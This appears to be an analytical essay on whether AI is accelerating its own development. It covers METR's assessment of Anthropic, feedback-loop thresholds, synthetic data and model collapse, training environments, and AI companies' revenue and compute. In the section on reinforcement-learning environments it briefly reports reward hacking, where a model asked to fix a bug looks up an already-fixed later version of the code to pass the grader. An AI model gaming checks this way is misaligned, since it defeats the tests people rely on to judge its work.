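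Even if an agent can beat a person on a budget of $1,000, a company can't double the gain by running it twice. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham, 2026) offers an explanation by comparing an agent to a fruit picker who can reach only some of the apples. The picker gets those quickly and cheaply, but a second picker of the same height finds none left within reach. People then have to pick the rest until a better model can reach more.

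In this model, each new generation of AI brings a one-time jump in progress. If jumps of the same size come at regular intervals, average growth is higher than it was without AI, but it doesn't keep rising. For progress to accelerate, each generation would have to put many more improvements within reach than the last, or arrive sooner. The NanoGPT runs fit this model well, but they cover a single problem, and AI developers may already have trained their systems on it.

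Contests like NanoGPT also give agents a clear score to improve. Most research has no such score, and agents have done worse there. In shadow evaluations in 2026, agents wrote papers on two unpublished research questions, and the researchers who had already worked on those questions rejected the papers. Two questions are too few to estimate a success rate, and these researchers may have been demanding judges of someone else's answer.

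Agents do better when they only have to choose the next step. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of research decisions made by people and by Claude, in which Mythos Preview made the better decision 64% of the time, compared with 50% for models from 2025. Good judgement at single steps doesn't guarantee a good paper, because a bad step early in a project can spoil the rest.

### Eight times as much code

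Records of finished work provide some evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026, the company's contributors added eight times as many lines of code per person per day to its shared software as they had between 2021 and 2024. It warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

How much more research this represents seems to depend on how well code can replace other work. Extra code alone achieves little if researchers also need more ideas and analysis to use it. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI makes each hour of coding eight times as productive but doesn't help with anything else. A researcher's total output then rises 2.2-fold if the elasticity of substitution between code and other work is 0.5, and 4.5-fold if it is 2.

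In July 2026, METR researcher Thomas Kwa pointed out that Anthropic's figure measures the amount of code, which is different from the speed of coding. The amount also depends on how much time people spend on it, and that makes the result much less sensitive to the elasticity. When the elasticity is exactly 1, the gain in a researcher's output is

8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

where 0.5 is the share of time that went to coding before AI. For other elasticities, Kwa calculated how fast coding must have become to produce eight times as much code, assuming that researchers divide their time sensibly:

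| Elasticity of substitution between code and other work | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Gain in a researcher's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114-fold | 3.5% | 2.6-fold |
| 0.5 | 23-fold | 17% | 2.8-fold |
| 1 | 8-fold | 50% | 2.8-fold |
| 2 | 4.8-fold | 83% | 2.9-fold |
| 3 | 4.2-fold | 95% | 3.1-fold |

When code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers spend less time coding as it gets faster. To produce eight times as much code in less time, they must have become enormously faster at it, and they can spend the time they save on everything else. When code is a good substitute, they spend more time coding, so a smaller speed-up is enough to produce the same amount. The two effects nearly cancel, most closely when code output rises about 7.4-fold.

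The estimated gain depends much more on the share of time that researchers used to spend coding. Kwa assumes half but is very unsure of that figure. The same formula gives a 1.7-fold gain if the share was a quarter and a 4.8-fold gain if it was three-quarters.

Anthropic's eightfold rise in lines of code also overstates the gain in output if the lines are less useful than before. In METR's first trial, developers wrote an estimated 1.83 times as many lines (between 1.2 and 2.6) on tasks where they could use AI. Dividing Anthropic's figure by 1.83 reduces the rise to about 4.4-fold. With that adjustment, a more detailed model, in which AI helps less with the most important code, gives a gain of about twofold in a researcher's output. People also write programs they would never have bothered with before, sometimes because it is fun. Kwa's best guess is a gain of about 2.5-fold, and others at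 METR disagree with the analysis.

Research also needs computing power, so a 2.5-fold gain in researchers' labour would speed it up by less than 2.5-fold. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt suggests estimating the overall speedup by raising the gain in labour to the power 0.55, which turns 2.8-fold into about 1.8-fold. Kwa uses this adjustment to explain how his estimate can agree with the Mythos Preview system card, which described the acceleration as "well short of" a doubling of Anthropic's overall pace.

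### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR examined Anthropic much more closely between 12 August and 29 October 2026 and published the results on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Anthropic provided benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and efficiency, records of its use of AI agents, and about 15 interviews with key staff, but withheld a few items as too sensitive.

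METR's main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Since October 2025, Anthropic's models' scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. From all the evidence, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

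The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given a lower figure of 1.7, because it left out Anthropic's newest unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these, which finished training between July and October. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could be explained by a single jump at Mythos Preview, with progress otherwise at its old rate. When the unreleased models are included, progress stayed faster after the jump.

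METR is confident that training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic used more of it each year, but its use grew no faster after October 2025 than before. The finding is valuable because outsiders can't see how much compute goes into each model.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR credited AI with about 80% of the current acceleration but called that number very uncertain. If the old pace was 1 and the new one is 1.9, AI would account for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase, and the pace without AI's contribution would have been about 1.2. METR also thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025.

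New methods can speed up progress even if AI didn't do the research behind them. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The first such model came out in 2024, within METR's comparison period, so the arrival of these models can't by itself explain why Anthropic sped up after October 2025. Later improvements to the same methods might explain part of it.

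Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures than METR did. In informal Slack polls, users of the most capable internal model estimated on average that AI made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because individual productivity gains don't translate directly into gains for the company. With Greenblatt's exponent, a true 12-fold gain in labour would amount to about 3.9 times as much research effort. The measured pace only doubled, so either the staff's estimates are far too high or much of the extra work adds little.

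Interviewees told METR that AI speeds up research mostly by assisting people and makes few contributions entirely on its own. METR saw some signs that these autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

METR found no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, data, training compute or experiment compute that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It isn't confident in this conclusion because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information. The finding applies to a company that keeps adding chips, so it doesn't settle whether AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would run short of compute for experiments, a question on which economists who study the software loop disagree.

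METR names several reasons why it might have overstated the acceleration. The index consists of tasks whose answers are easy to check, and AI may be improving more slowly at other work. Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, making the later pace look fast by comparison. The estimate could also be too low, because some growth rates had risen further in recent months and the index has sometimes understated how much more useful new models were in practice.

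### Redactions and reactions

METR got access on the condition that Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's report of about 100 pages. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. METR published its overall conclusions freely, and it could disclose the removals and say which conclusions depended on the missing material. It acknowledged that the public has to trust its judgement more than is ideal. Even METR and Anthropic researchers who saw all the evidence were unsure how to fit it together.

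Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that describing exactly what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, though "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI is speeding up the research.

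The argument is reasonable for details of training methods but weaker for a summary number such as the growth rate of research effort. That number would help outsiders estimate how strong the feedback loop is and would give competitors little to copy. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in secrecy, as McCandlish acknowledged, and it was about to sell shares to the public.

METR published a second report on the same day, about a risk report that Anthropic had released in August. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR compared the public report with a private version and other internal data and concluded that the public version understated the acceleration. This was the second time in 2026 that METR had found an Anthropic risk report inadequate, after a review it published in May.

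METR's staff had not expected such a large acceleration. They thought it would require a remarkable increase in some input other than training compute, because ideas get harder to find. Ajeya Cotra of METR read the report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy. Mowshowitz thinks a simple extrapolation implies that AI will do all AI research within a year. That goes well beyond METR's finding that Anthropic's pace doubled while people still directed the work.

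### Whether the speed-up can sustain itself

A doubling of the pace might be the start of a self-sustaining acceleration or a one-time gain. In the calibration that Cunningham and colleagues published in September 2026, two months before METR's assessment, progress accelerates by itself only if each extra ECI point adds more than about 15% to research effort.

That threshold rests on two estimates. The first, the returns to research, is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both roughly triple each year, which gives ln 3 / ln 3 = 1. The second is the gain in ECI points per unit of algorithmic progress, which comes from comparing models' scores with their training compute. Multiplying compute by about 2.7 (one unit on a natural logarithmic scale) adds about 6.5 points, and an equal gain in algorithmic efficiency is assumed to do the same.

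Together the two estimates give the threshold:

1 / (1 × 6.5) ≈ 0.15

Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

The fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported, spread over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8, falls short of that:

ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.09

At about 9% per point, the strength of the loop is 0.09 × 6.5, or a little under 0.6. Even 9% is probably too high, because labour is not the only input to research. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55, the 9% falls to about 5%.

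The threshold is uncertain too, because it depends heavily on which estimate of growth in algorithmic efficiency one uses:

| Growth in algorithmic efficiency per year | Growth in research effort per year | Returns to research | Gain in research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 3-fold | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 3-fold | 2.1 | 7% |
| 3-fold | 5-fold | 0.7 | 23% |

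If the tenfold estimate is right and research effort only tripled, the 9% record would already be above the threshold, though the 5% figure would not. The last row shows the effect of faster growth in research effort, which is also possible. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months, but Cunningham and colleagues left this out because the share started very small.

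METR's findings don't clearly change the comparison. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in March 2026 and a 12-fold gain in October, so their reported productivity tripled in seven months. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives growth rates for Anthropic's index of 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, or about 9 to 17 points in seven months. A tripling then works out at 7% to 12% per point, which is still below 15% even if the staff's figures are accurate. The faster growth rate fits METR's results better, and it gives the lower percentage.

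A loop too weak to sustain an acceleration could also produce the doubled pace. Suppose the loop's strength is 0.5, half of what a sustained acceleration requires, and growth in chips and staff would by itself improve AI by 10% a year. That improvement speeds up research enough to add another 5%, which adds 2.5%, and so on, until growth settles at 20% a year. The pace stays doubled as long as chips and staff keep growing, and slows if they stop. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, a 1.9-fold pace corresponds to a strength of about 0.47 once growth has settled.

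But growth at Anthropic may not have settled. A loop with a strength above 1 would also pass through 1.9 times the old pace as it accelerated, so a single measurement isn't enough to distinguish it from a loop with a strength of 0.47. Further measurements could help, because with a constant strength of 0.47 and steady growth in outside inputs, the pace should stop rising at around its present level, whereas a strength above 1 would push it to three or four times the old pace and beyond. The recent increases that METR noticed in some growth rates could be an early sign of such a loop, or part of the approach to a steady pace about twice the old one.

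## Models that produce training data for other models

AI also contributes to its own development by producing training data for later models, which developers call synthetic data. A model writes problems, attempts solutions or builds practice environments, a check removes the bad output, and a later model trains on the rest. Epoch AI credits reasoning models with the recent acceleration in AI capabilities. These models learned partly in this way, starting with OpenAI's o1, which trained on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers.

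### One cycle, and what the check adds

Suppose a developer wants a model to get better at fixing software bugs. Barber and Denain (2026), in *An FAQ on reinforcement learning environments*, describe how this works, based on interviews with 18 people at AI companies and their suppliers. The model practises in a reinforcement-learning environment, in this case a copy of a program's code with the tools to edit and run it. A task tells the model what to fix, and a grader scores the result. One cycle goes roughly like this:

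1. The model attempts the task many times, say 64.
2. The grader runs the program's tests on each attempt.
3. Training makes the model more likely to do what it did in the attempts that passed. Developers can also collect those attempts and train another model to imitate them.
4. Once the model passes about 70% of the time, the developer may drop the task for harder ones, including some that the model could never solve before.

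Training on all 64 attempts would teach the model to behave as it already does. The tests add new information by showing which attempts worked. Each test result supplies at most one bit, and none if the result was certain beforehand. Developers therefore avoid tasks that the model always passes, and they usually want it to succeed at least 2% to 3% of the time.

In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) measured how often a model produces an accurate answer but fails to identify it. They trained a small model to calculate the eigenvalues of 5-by-5 matrices. Its first answer was accurate to within 1% in 20.2% of cases. When it produced 50 candidate answers, at least one was that accurate in 60.4% of cases, but the candidate the model rated most likely was that accurate in only 19.2%.

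An imperfect check can be good enough. For yes-or-no questions and unlimited data, Feng and colleagues proved that a simple model trained on the surviving answers becomes perfectly accurate if

share of wrong answers before the check < 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

where φ is the chance that the check passes a right answer and ψ the chance that it passes a wrong one. This just means that right answers have to outnumber wrong ones after the check. The requirement becomes much stricter as tasks get harder. If the check passes every right answer, the results are:

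| Right answers before the check | Wrong answers that the check passes | Right answers after the check |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 91% |
| 5% | 10% | 34% |
| 5% | 1% | 84% |
| 5% | 0.1% | 98% |

Training can also make a check less reliable, because it rewards the model for exploiting the check's mistakes. For example, a model that is supposed to fix a bug may look up a later version of the code in which someone has already fixed it. AI developers call this reward hacking, and the people Barber and Denain interviewed consistently named resistance to it as the most important quality of an environment.

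In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained an image generator on only 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it 40 times on its own output. With an outside check on that output, its digits ended up looking about as good as those of a generator trained on 60,000 real images. Without the check, they degraded badly. But the paper's theory predicts that the gains level off, and may reverse, unless the check is perfectly reliable, because the model gradually takes on the checker's knowledge, including its errors.

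A human or AI judge can therefore improve a model only up to a point. But a program that verifies proofs can check even a proof that nobody has thought of before, which is a large part of why the loop works so well in mathematics.

### Two earlier worries about data

Language models first learn from human writing, and in 2024 developers seemed likely to run out of it soon. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated the stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, adjusted for quality and repeated use. The largest training sets had about 10 trillion tokens and were growing 2.4-fold a year. At that pace they would reach 300 trillion in just under four years. The researchers projected that developers would exhaust the stock between 2026 and 2032, most likely in 2028.

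Demand is growing so fast that doubling the stock of text would delay the date it runs out by less than ten months. Villalobos and colleagues also considered hiring people to write more. Paying ten million people to type eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

The projected date is still ahead, and Chan and colleagues still use 2028, citing this projection. But they note that recent progress in mathematics and coding has relied on synthetic data and fast feedback instead. Villalobos and colleagues had already named synthetic data as one of the most promising ways around the shortage. Running out of human text now seems to limit one stage of training, and it matters most for skills that models can't practise with reliable checks on their answers.

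The other worry was that synthetic data would ruin the models that trained on it. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, trained a second on the first one's output, and so on. Quality fell over the generations, an effect they called model collapse.

When models train on the output of earlier models, rare facts disappear first. If one document in a thousand mentions a fact, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes a thousand documents, there is a 37% chance that none of them mentions it. The next model, trained on those documents, then can't learn the fact. Each further generation brings the same risk, and nothing restores a lost fact. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a random 10% of the original data in each generation, performance fell only slightly.

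In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) replied that new data normally add to old data instead of replacing them. They worked out the consequences in a simple statistical model. If each generation's output replaces the previous data, every generation adds the same amount of error, so ten generations produce ten times the original error. If the data accumulate, the second generation adds only a quarter as much as the first, the third a ninth, and so on:

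1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … ≈ 1.64

The error never exceeds about 1.64 times its original level, however many generations follow. In experiments, accumulating data prevented any decline in small language models, but image generators still got slowly worse. The "real" text in the language experiments was itself a set of children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

According to *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025), models trained on a growing mixture of real and synthetic data end up worse than models trained only on real data, even though the damage is limited. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a more pessimistic result, a proof that even 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows.

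That result is hard to reconcile with what has happened since. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026) quotes a projection that up to 74% of newly indexed web pages may contain text that AI wrote or edited. Models have kept improving anyway, most likely because developers still have the older human text and select what they add to it. *Learning from Synthetic Data* (2026) summarizes earlier research as showing that adding synthetic data carelessly can cause collapse, while careful selection can prevent it or even improve performance.

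### Better algorithms or better data

Researchers usually estimate algorithmic progress as whatever improvement remains after accounting for computing power. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Millidge argues that much of this remainder comes from better training data. The main example is Qwen3, a 2025 Chinese model with almost the same design as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023. Qwen3 performs far better, and Millidge attributes almost all of the difference to a larger training set with a great deal of synthetic mathematics and code.

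Millidge presents this as a judgement from experience and suggests testing it by combining old and new designs with old and new data. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an essay on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, reports such an experiment with small models. Between 2019 and 2025, better data reduced the computing power needed for a given score 12-fold, and better designs and training methods reduced it 3.7-fold.

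The essay's own figures suggest that the two gains overlap, although it calls them mostly independent. Independent gains would multiply to about 44-fold, but the measured joint gain was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. The experiment used easy multiple-choice tests and models far too small for methods that help only at scale. It supports Millidge for small models but provides little evidence about the largest ones. It also left out synthetic data, so most of the data gains it measured came from selecting web pages more carefully.

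Others are more optimistic about data. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) compared more than 200 models. As Cunningham and colleagues describe the argument, most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same amount of data, so data need not become a bottleneck.

These positions are closer than they seem, because a better learning method and a better set of texts both let a model reach the same score with fewer tokens. It is hard to tell the two apart by comparing finished models. Anson Ho later acknowledged in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) that "algorithmic progress" is a bit of a misnomer because it includes better data.

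Cunningham and colleagues think filtering web text gives a one-time boost, while companies could produce much more data for later stages of training and perhaps automate the work. This difference affects forecasts of the software loop. If much of the past gain came from filtering, estimates of r based on that period are too high for the future. But AI could probably take over research such as testing different data mixtures early, as Ryan Greenblatt points out in a remark quoted on Patel's site.

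### What companies still buy from people

AI companies pay experts for tasks and graders, and this spending has grown quickly, which suggests that models cannot yet produce good tasks and reliable graders by themselves. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* puts outside purchases of data at billions of dollars a year, compared with tens of billions for computing power.

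Mercor, which hires lawyers, doctors and other professionals to write tasks and grade answers, is one of the main suppliers. It earned $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, and about 91% came from companies that build foundation models. These figures come from The Information, as relayed by ifeng's *The AI "data factory" behind OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). About two-thirds of revenue goes to the experts, which implies they received roughly $400 million in those six months. In November Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion. Foody (2026) claims in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that demand for specialized knowledge grows as models improve. Foody runs Mercor and has an interest in this being true, but Mercor's revenue so far is consistent with the claim.

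Environments are a separate expense. Barber and Denain cite a report that in 2025 Anthropic discussed spending over $1 billion on them within a year. A task typically costs $200 to $2,000. A copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a good copy of a complicated product such as Slack can cost $300,000. By one estimate, training on one task uses about $2,400 of computing power, so a faulty task can waste more money than it cost to make.

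The main obstacle to making more training environments is keeping their quality high. Suppliers told Barber and Denain that finding experts is easier than managing them and checking their work. One researcher worried about how to make sure that contractors weren't just having language models do the work, which suggests that AI-written tasks are not as good. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds environments for AI developers, told Transformer that "if you try to do it too quickly, you'll just produce slop."

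These payments are a growing outside input, so the data loop is not yet self-sustaining in Cunningham and colleagues' sense. The experts' share of the work could shrink quickly if models learned to write reliable graders. But if a model writes its own grader, the grader may share the mistakes it is supposed to catch.

### Whether practice on checkable tasks carries over

Developers would need far fewer environments if skill at mathematics and coding carried over to other work. The evidence so far is mixed. SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* reports that OpenAI's o1 improved most in subjects with checkable answers. Its successor, o3, could work out where a photograph was taken, although OpenAI had not explicitly trained it to do so. Skill did carry over in this case, but to another task with a checkable answer. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy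 to make but transfer less well than others.

It is harder to show that training carries over to work without clear answers, partly because such work is hard to test for the same reason it is hard to train on. Most of the debate therefore rests on general arguments. Tom Davidson of Forethought told Transformer that an AI able to learn many digital skills quickly has probably found an efficient general way of learning, which would need little human data in each new field. Learning this efficiently is possible for people, since a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours.

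Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, replies that even AI research depends on knowledge that nobody has written down, such as how to run many projects at once. Collecting it could take months or years. Davidson shows what a better learning method would achieve, but not how soon anyone will find one. Reed's argument is therefore stronger for the next few years than for the long run.

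### Narrow and broad capabilities

If gains don't carry over, AI could speed up its own development without speeding up much else. Cunningham and colleagues describe this by separating narrow capabilities, which help improve AI algorithms, from broad capabilities, which raise economic output but don't feed back into AI research.

For broad capabilities to accelerate along with algorithmic efficiency, the usual condition gains an extra term, s:

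strength of the feedback + s > 1

Here s is the percentage change in the benefit that broad capabilities get from better algorithms each time algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%. If the benefit stays the same, s is zero, and broad capabilities and algorithmic efficiency accelerate together. If better algorithms help less and less with broad tasks, s is negative.

Suppose the feedback has a strength of 1.2 and s is −0.5. After a tenfold gain in efficiency, algorithms improve about 1.6 times as fast as they did at the start, but broad capabilities improve only half as fast as they did at the start. A company could then report accelerating research progress while its customers noticed less change each year.

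The record of 2026 partly fits this picture. Cunningham and colleagues report that AI systems generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimization problem. AI has also done well in mathematics, including on the Navier–Stokes problem. Meanwhile, in a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had not affected their company's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

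The survey is weak evidence about what current models can do. It mostly covers years when models were much less capable, and companies take time to adopt new tools even when the tools work.

Results within AI research are more informative, and they don't divide neatly into narrow and broad. AI systems that do well at optimization have low pass rates on complex debugging. Chan and colleagues report that even GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. Debugging is part of AI research, and a successful fix is usually easy to confirm. That is evidently not enough if the model rarely finds the solution, since it then has few successes to learn from. The narrow loop may therefore miss some tasks even when their results are easy to check.

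AI has nevertheless progressed quickly at research work. According to Chan and colleagues, the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. This rise is hard to explain if models are improving only at well-defined optimization problems. Coding also falls on both sides of the division that Cunningham and colleagues draw, because it feeds AI research and is valuable work in itself. They accept that such a clean division is a simplification, and they expect any early acceleration to cover mathematics and software generally, not just AI research.

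Developers are also trying to make more kinds of work checkable. Barber and Denain describe growing demand for environments in which models practise office work, such as filing expense reports, updating customer records or building spreadsheets. Training in many such environments could make models more broadly capable even if skills don't carry over from one kind of work to another, but each new kind needs its own tasks and graders. The approach suits jobs whose results can be graded immediately, and is much less useful for managing a company or choosing a drug target, where results may take years to appear.

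## AI revenue, chips and electric power

AI companies increasingly pay for experts, training environments and chips with money their own models earn. A more capable model brings in revenue and attracts investors. The company spends that money on chips and electric power, which it uses to train and run an even more capable model. Davidson and colleagues include this loop, at the scale of a whole economy, in their condition for explosive growth. Cunningham and colleagues point out that it is also already running inside individual companies.

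The economic loop could relieve a bottleneck in the software loop by supplying more chips for experiments, but it is much slower because new chips and factories take years. Even renting computing power takes time. Anthropic usually books most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss as $895 billion computing commitments raise IPO*. Revenue from today's model therefore mostly pays for computing power that arrives at least one model generation later.

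### When spending outgrows income

Spending can grow faster than income for a while, if investors make up the difference, but not indefinitely. Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, quotes a Goldman Sachs projection that Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle would spend about $764 billion in 2026, mainly on AI infrastructure, and puts the yearly growth of such spending at roughly 76%. American GDP is just over $30 trillion, according to Report's *AI rapidly improving, could vastly boost US GDP, Anthropic's Clark tells policymakers* (2026). If that spending keeps growing at 76% a year and GDP grows at 5%, the figures run like this:

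| Year | Spending | GDP | Spending as a share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $0.76 trillion | $30 trillion | 2.5% |
| 2028 | $2.4 trillion | $33 trillion | 7% |
| 2030 | $7.3 trillion | $36 trillion | 20% |
| 2032 | $23 trillion | $40 trillion | 56% |
| 2034 | $70 trillion | $44 trillion | 159% |

The last row is impossible, and the trend would presumably break well before it. Measured against world output, which is roughly four times American output, spending would reach each share less than three years later. Faster economic growth wouldn't lower the shares much either. In one scenario from an Anthropic model, American output reaches $44 trillion by 2030, and spending would still be 17% of it. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4% to 5% as a more reasonable baseline.

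The economist Basil Halperin calls this problem "running out of GDP". His paper on it is forthcoming, but Cunningham and colleagues, who include Halperin, give the main idea, which is that productivity may not grow fast enough to support continued investment in AI research.

Computing power would keep growing after that point, because chips keep getting better for the price. Heffernan, in *The 2030 Compute Landscape*, quotes an Epoch AI estimate that computing power per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023. If spending also grows 76% a year, the computing power added each year is 2.6 times the amount added the year before. If spending grew by only 5% a year, the multiple would be about 1.6, and the amount added would double about every 19 months instead of about every nine.

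Such extrapolations can show that a trend must end, but they are less useful for predicting when. World Commerce Review's *The tension between AI and productivity* extrapolated from the growth in training costs up to 2023 and projected that a single model would cost $60 billion to train in 2030 and nearly $6 trillion in 2035. The 2035 figure is implausible, but we can't tell from it whether the trend will break in 2028 or 2033.

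### What Anthropic earns and owes

Anthropic's finances show how strong the loop is at one company. Its amended filing of November 2026 gives these results, as reported in Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* and Digitec's *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth*:

| | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Growth over the previous quarter | 144% | 47% |
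| Operating result | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |
| Net loss | $66.3 billion | $23.3 billion |

Anthropic's net losses are a poor measure of its business, since most of the loss for the year so far comes from changes in the accounting value of convertible notes and similar liabilities. The operating loss is more informative. Customers wanted more computing power than Anthropic had, so it bought $5 billion worth at short notice, at much higher prices than in its long-term contracts. A $2 billion non-cash charge for a donation-matching programme also added to the operating loss.

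Over a longer period, revenue has grown much faster than spending on computing. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was about 13 times what it was in the same period of 2025, while its computing and infrastructure expenses were 4.3 times as high. Those expenses fell from about $1.70 to about 57 cents per dollar of revenue. By this measure the loop became considerably stronger, because each dollar spent on computing supported about three times as much revenue.

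Revenue growth has since slowed. If sustained for a year, a quarterly rise of 144% would multiply revenue by 35, and one of 47% would multiply it by 4.7. In spring 2026, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* found that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, had grown 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of eightfold a year since. Much of this apparent acceleration came from Anthropic becoming a larger share of the total, as it was growing about tenfold a year while OpenAI grew three- to fourfold. Todd asked whether Anthropic would keep its pace after catching up or slow towards OpenAI's. One quarter isn't enough to answer that, but it suggests Anthropic will slow.

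Anthropic has also promised to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. That equals 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's pace. Only about $70 billion is due within 12 months. The company had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and the Associated Press reported that the company's November share offering raised about $81 billion more. The later payments depend on revenue growth that hasn't happened yet. Digitec calculates that if revenue kept growing by 47% a quarter, it would total $200 billion over the next four quarters.

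Cunningham and colleagues note that outside investment, rather than revenue, pays for most of what AI companies spend. Investors' expectations therefore matter as much as sales, and spending could fall much faster than revenue if investors lost confidence. Borrowing could also be expensive. According to Digitec, the investment company Blackstone expects Anthropic's credit rating to be BB+, just below investment grade. Cunningham and colleagues also cite evidence that users get far more value from chatbots than the companies earn from them, which weakens the loop because that extra value doesn't give the companies money for chips.

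### How fast the supply of computing power grows

Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. In 2023 it had grown roughly sixfold, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 set off a rush for Nvidia's H100 chip. Some evidence suggests that growth has slowed further since 2024, but it isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. So far, more revenue and investment have sustained very fast growth in chip supply without raising the growth rate.

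Stanford's AI Index 2026, as reported in Business Today's *Hidden AI cost*, estimated that the world's total AI computing capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. In the year to mid-2026 it grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

Capacity to run AI agents grew faster, increasing 4.6-fold in the same year. The Russian trade report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) describes how Epoch AI calculated this figure. Epoch AI's index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when each has a 262,000-token context already in memory. A chip's score therefore depends on the size and speed of its memory as well as how fast it calculates. By this measure, Nvidia's Blackwell chips provide 73% of the world's agent capacity but only half of its peak computing power. The index measures potential performance, and when Epoch AI checked it on one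 model, a Blackwell system reached only about half the estimated throughput.

Epoch AI expects this growth to slow. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year earlier, and total capacity can't keep growing 4.6-fold a year if additions grow only 3.3-fold. Part of the growth also came from a one-time jump in agent capacity per chip, which rose eightfold from the H200 to the GB300, a Blackwell chip. The next step, to Rubin, should raise it only about 2.2-fold.

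The largest training runs have grown faster than the supply of chips. Epoch AI estimates that they have grown about fivefold a year since 2020, although estimates for models since 2024 are uncertain. If the stock of chips grows 2.6-fold a year, the largest run's share of it nearly doubles each year. A share that started at 1% of the world's capacity would reach 100% in about seven years.

Judging by rental prices, demand for computing power seems to have outgrown supply. Todd reports that these prices used to fall by about 30% a year, then rose by 30% in four months in early 2026. Higher prices normally increase supply, but how quickly depends on what is scarce.

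### Memory, factories, power and neighbours

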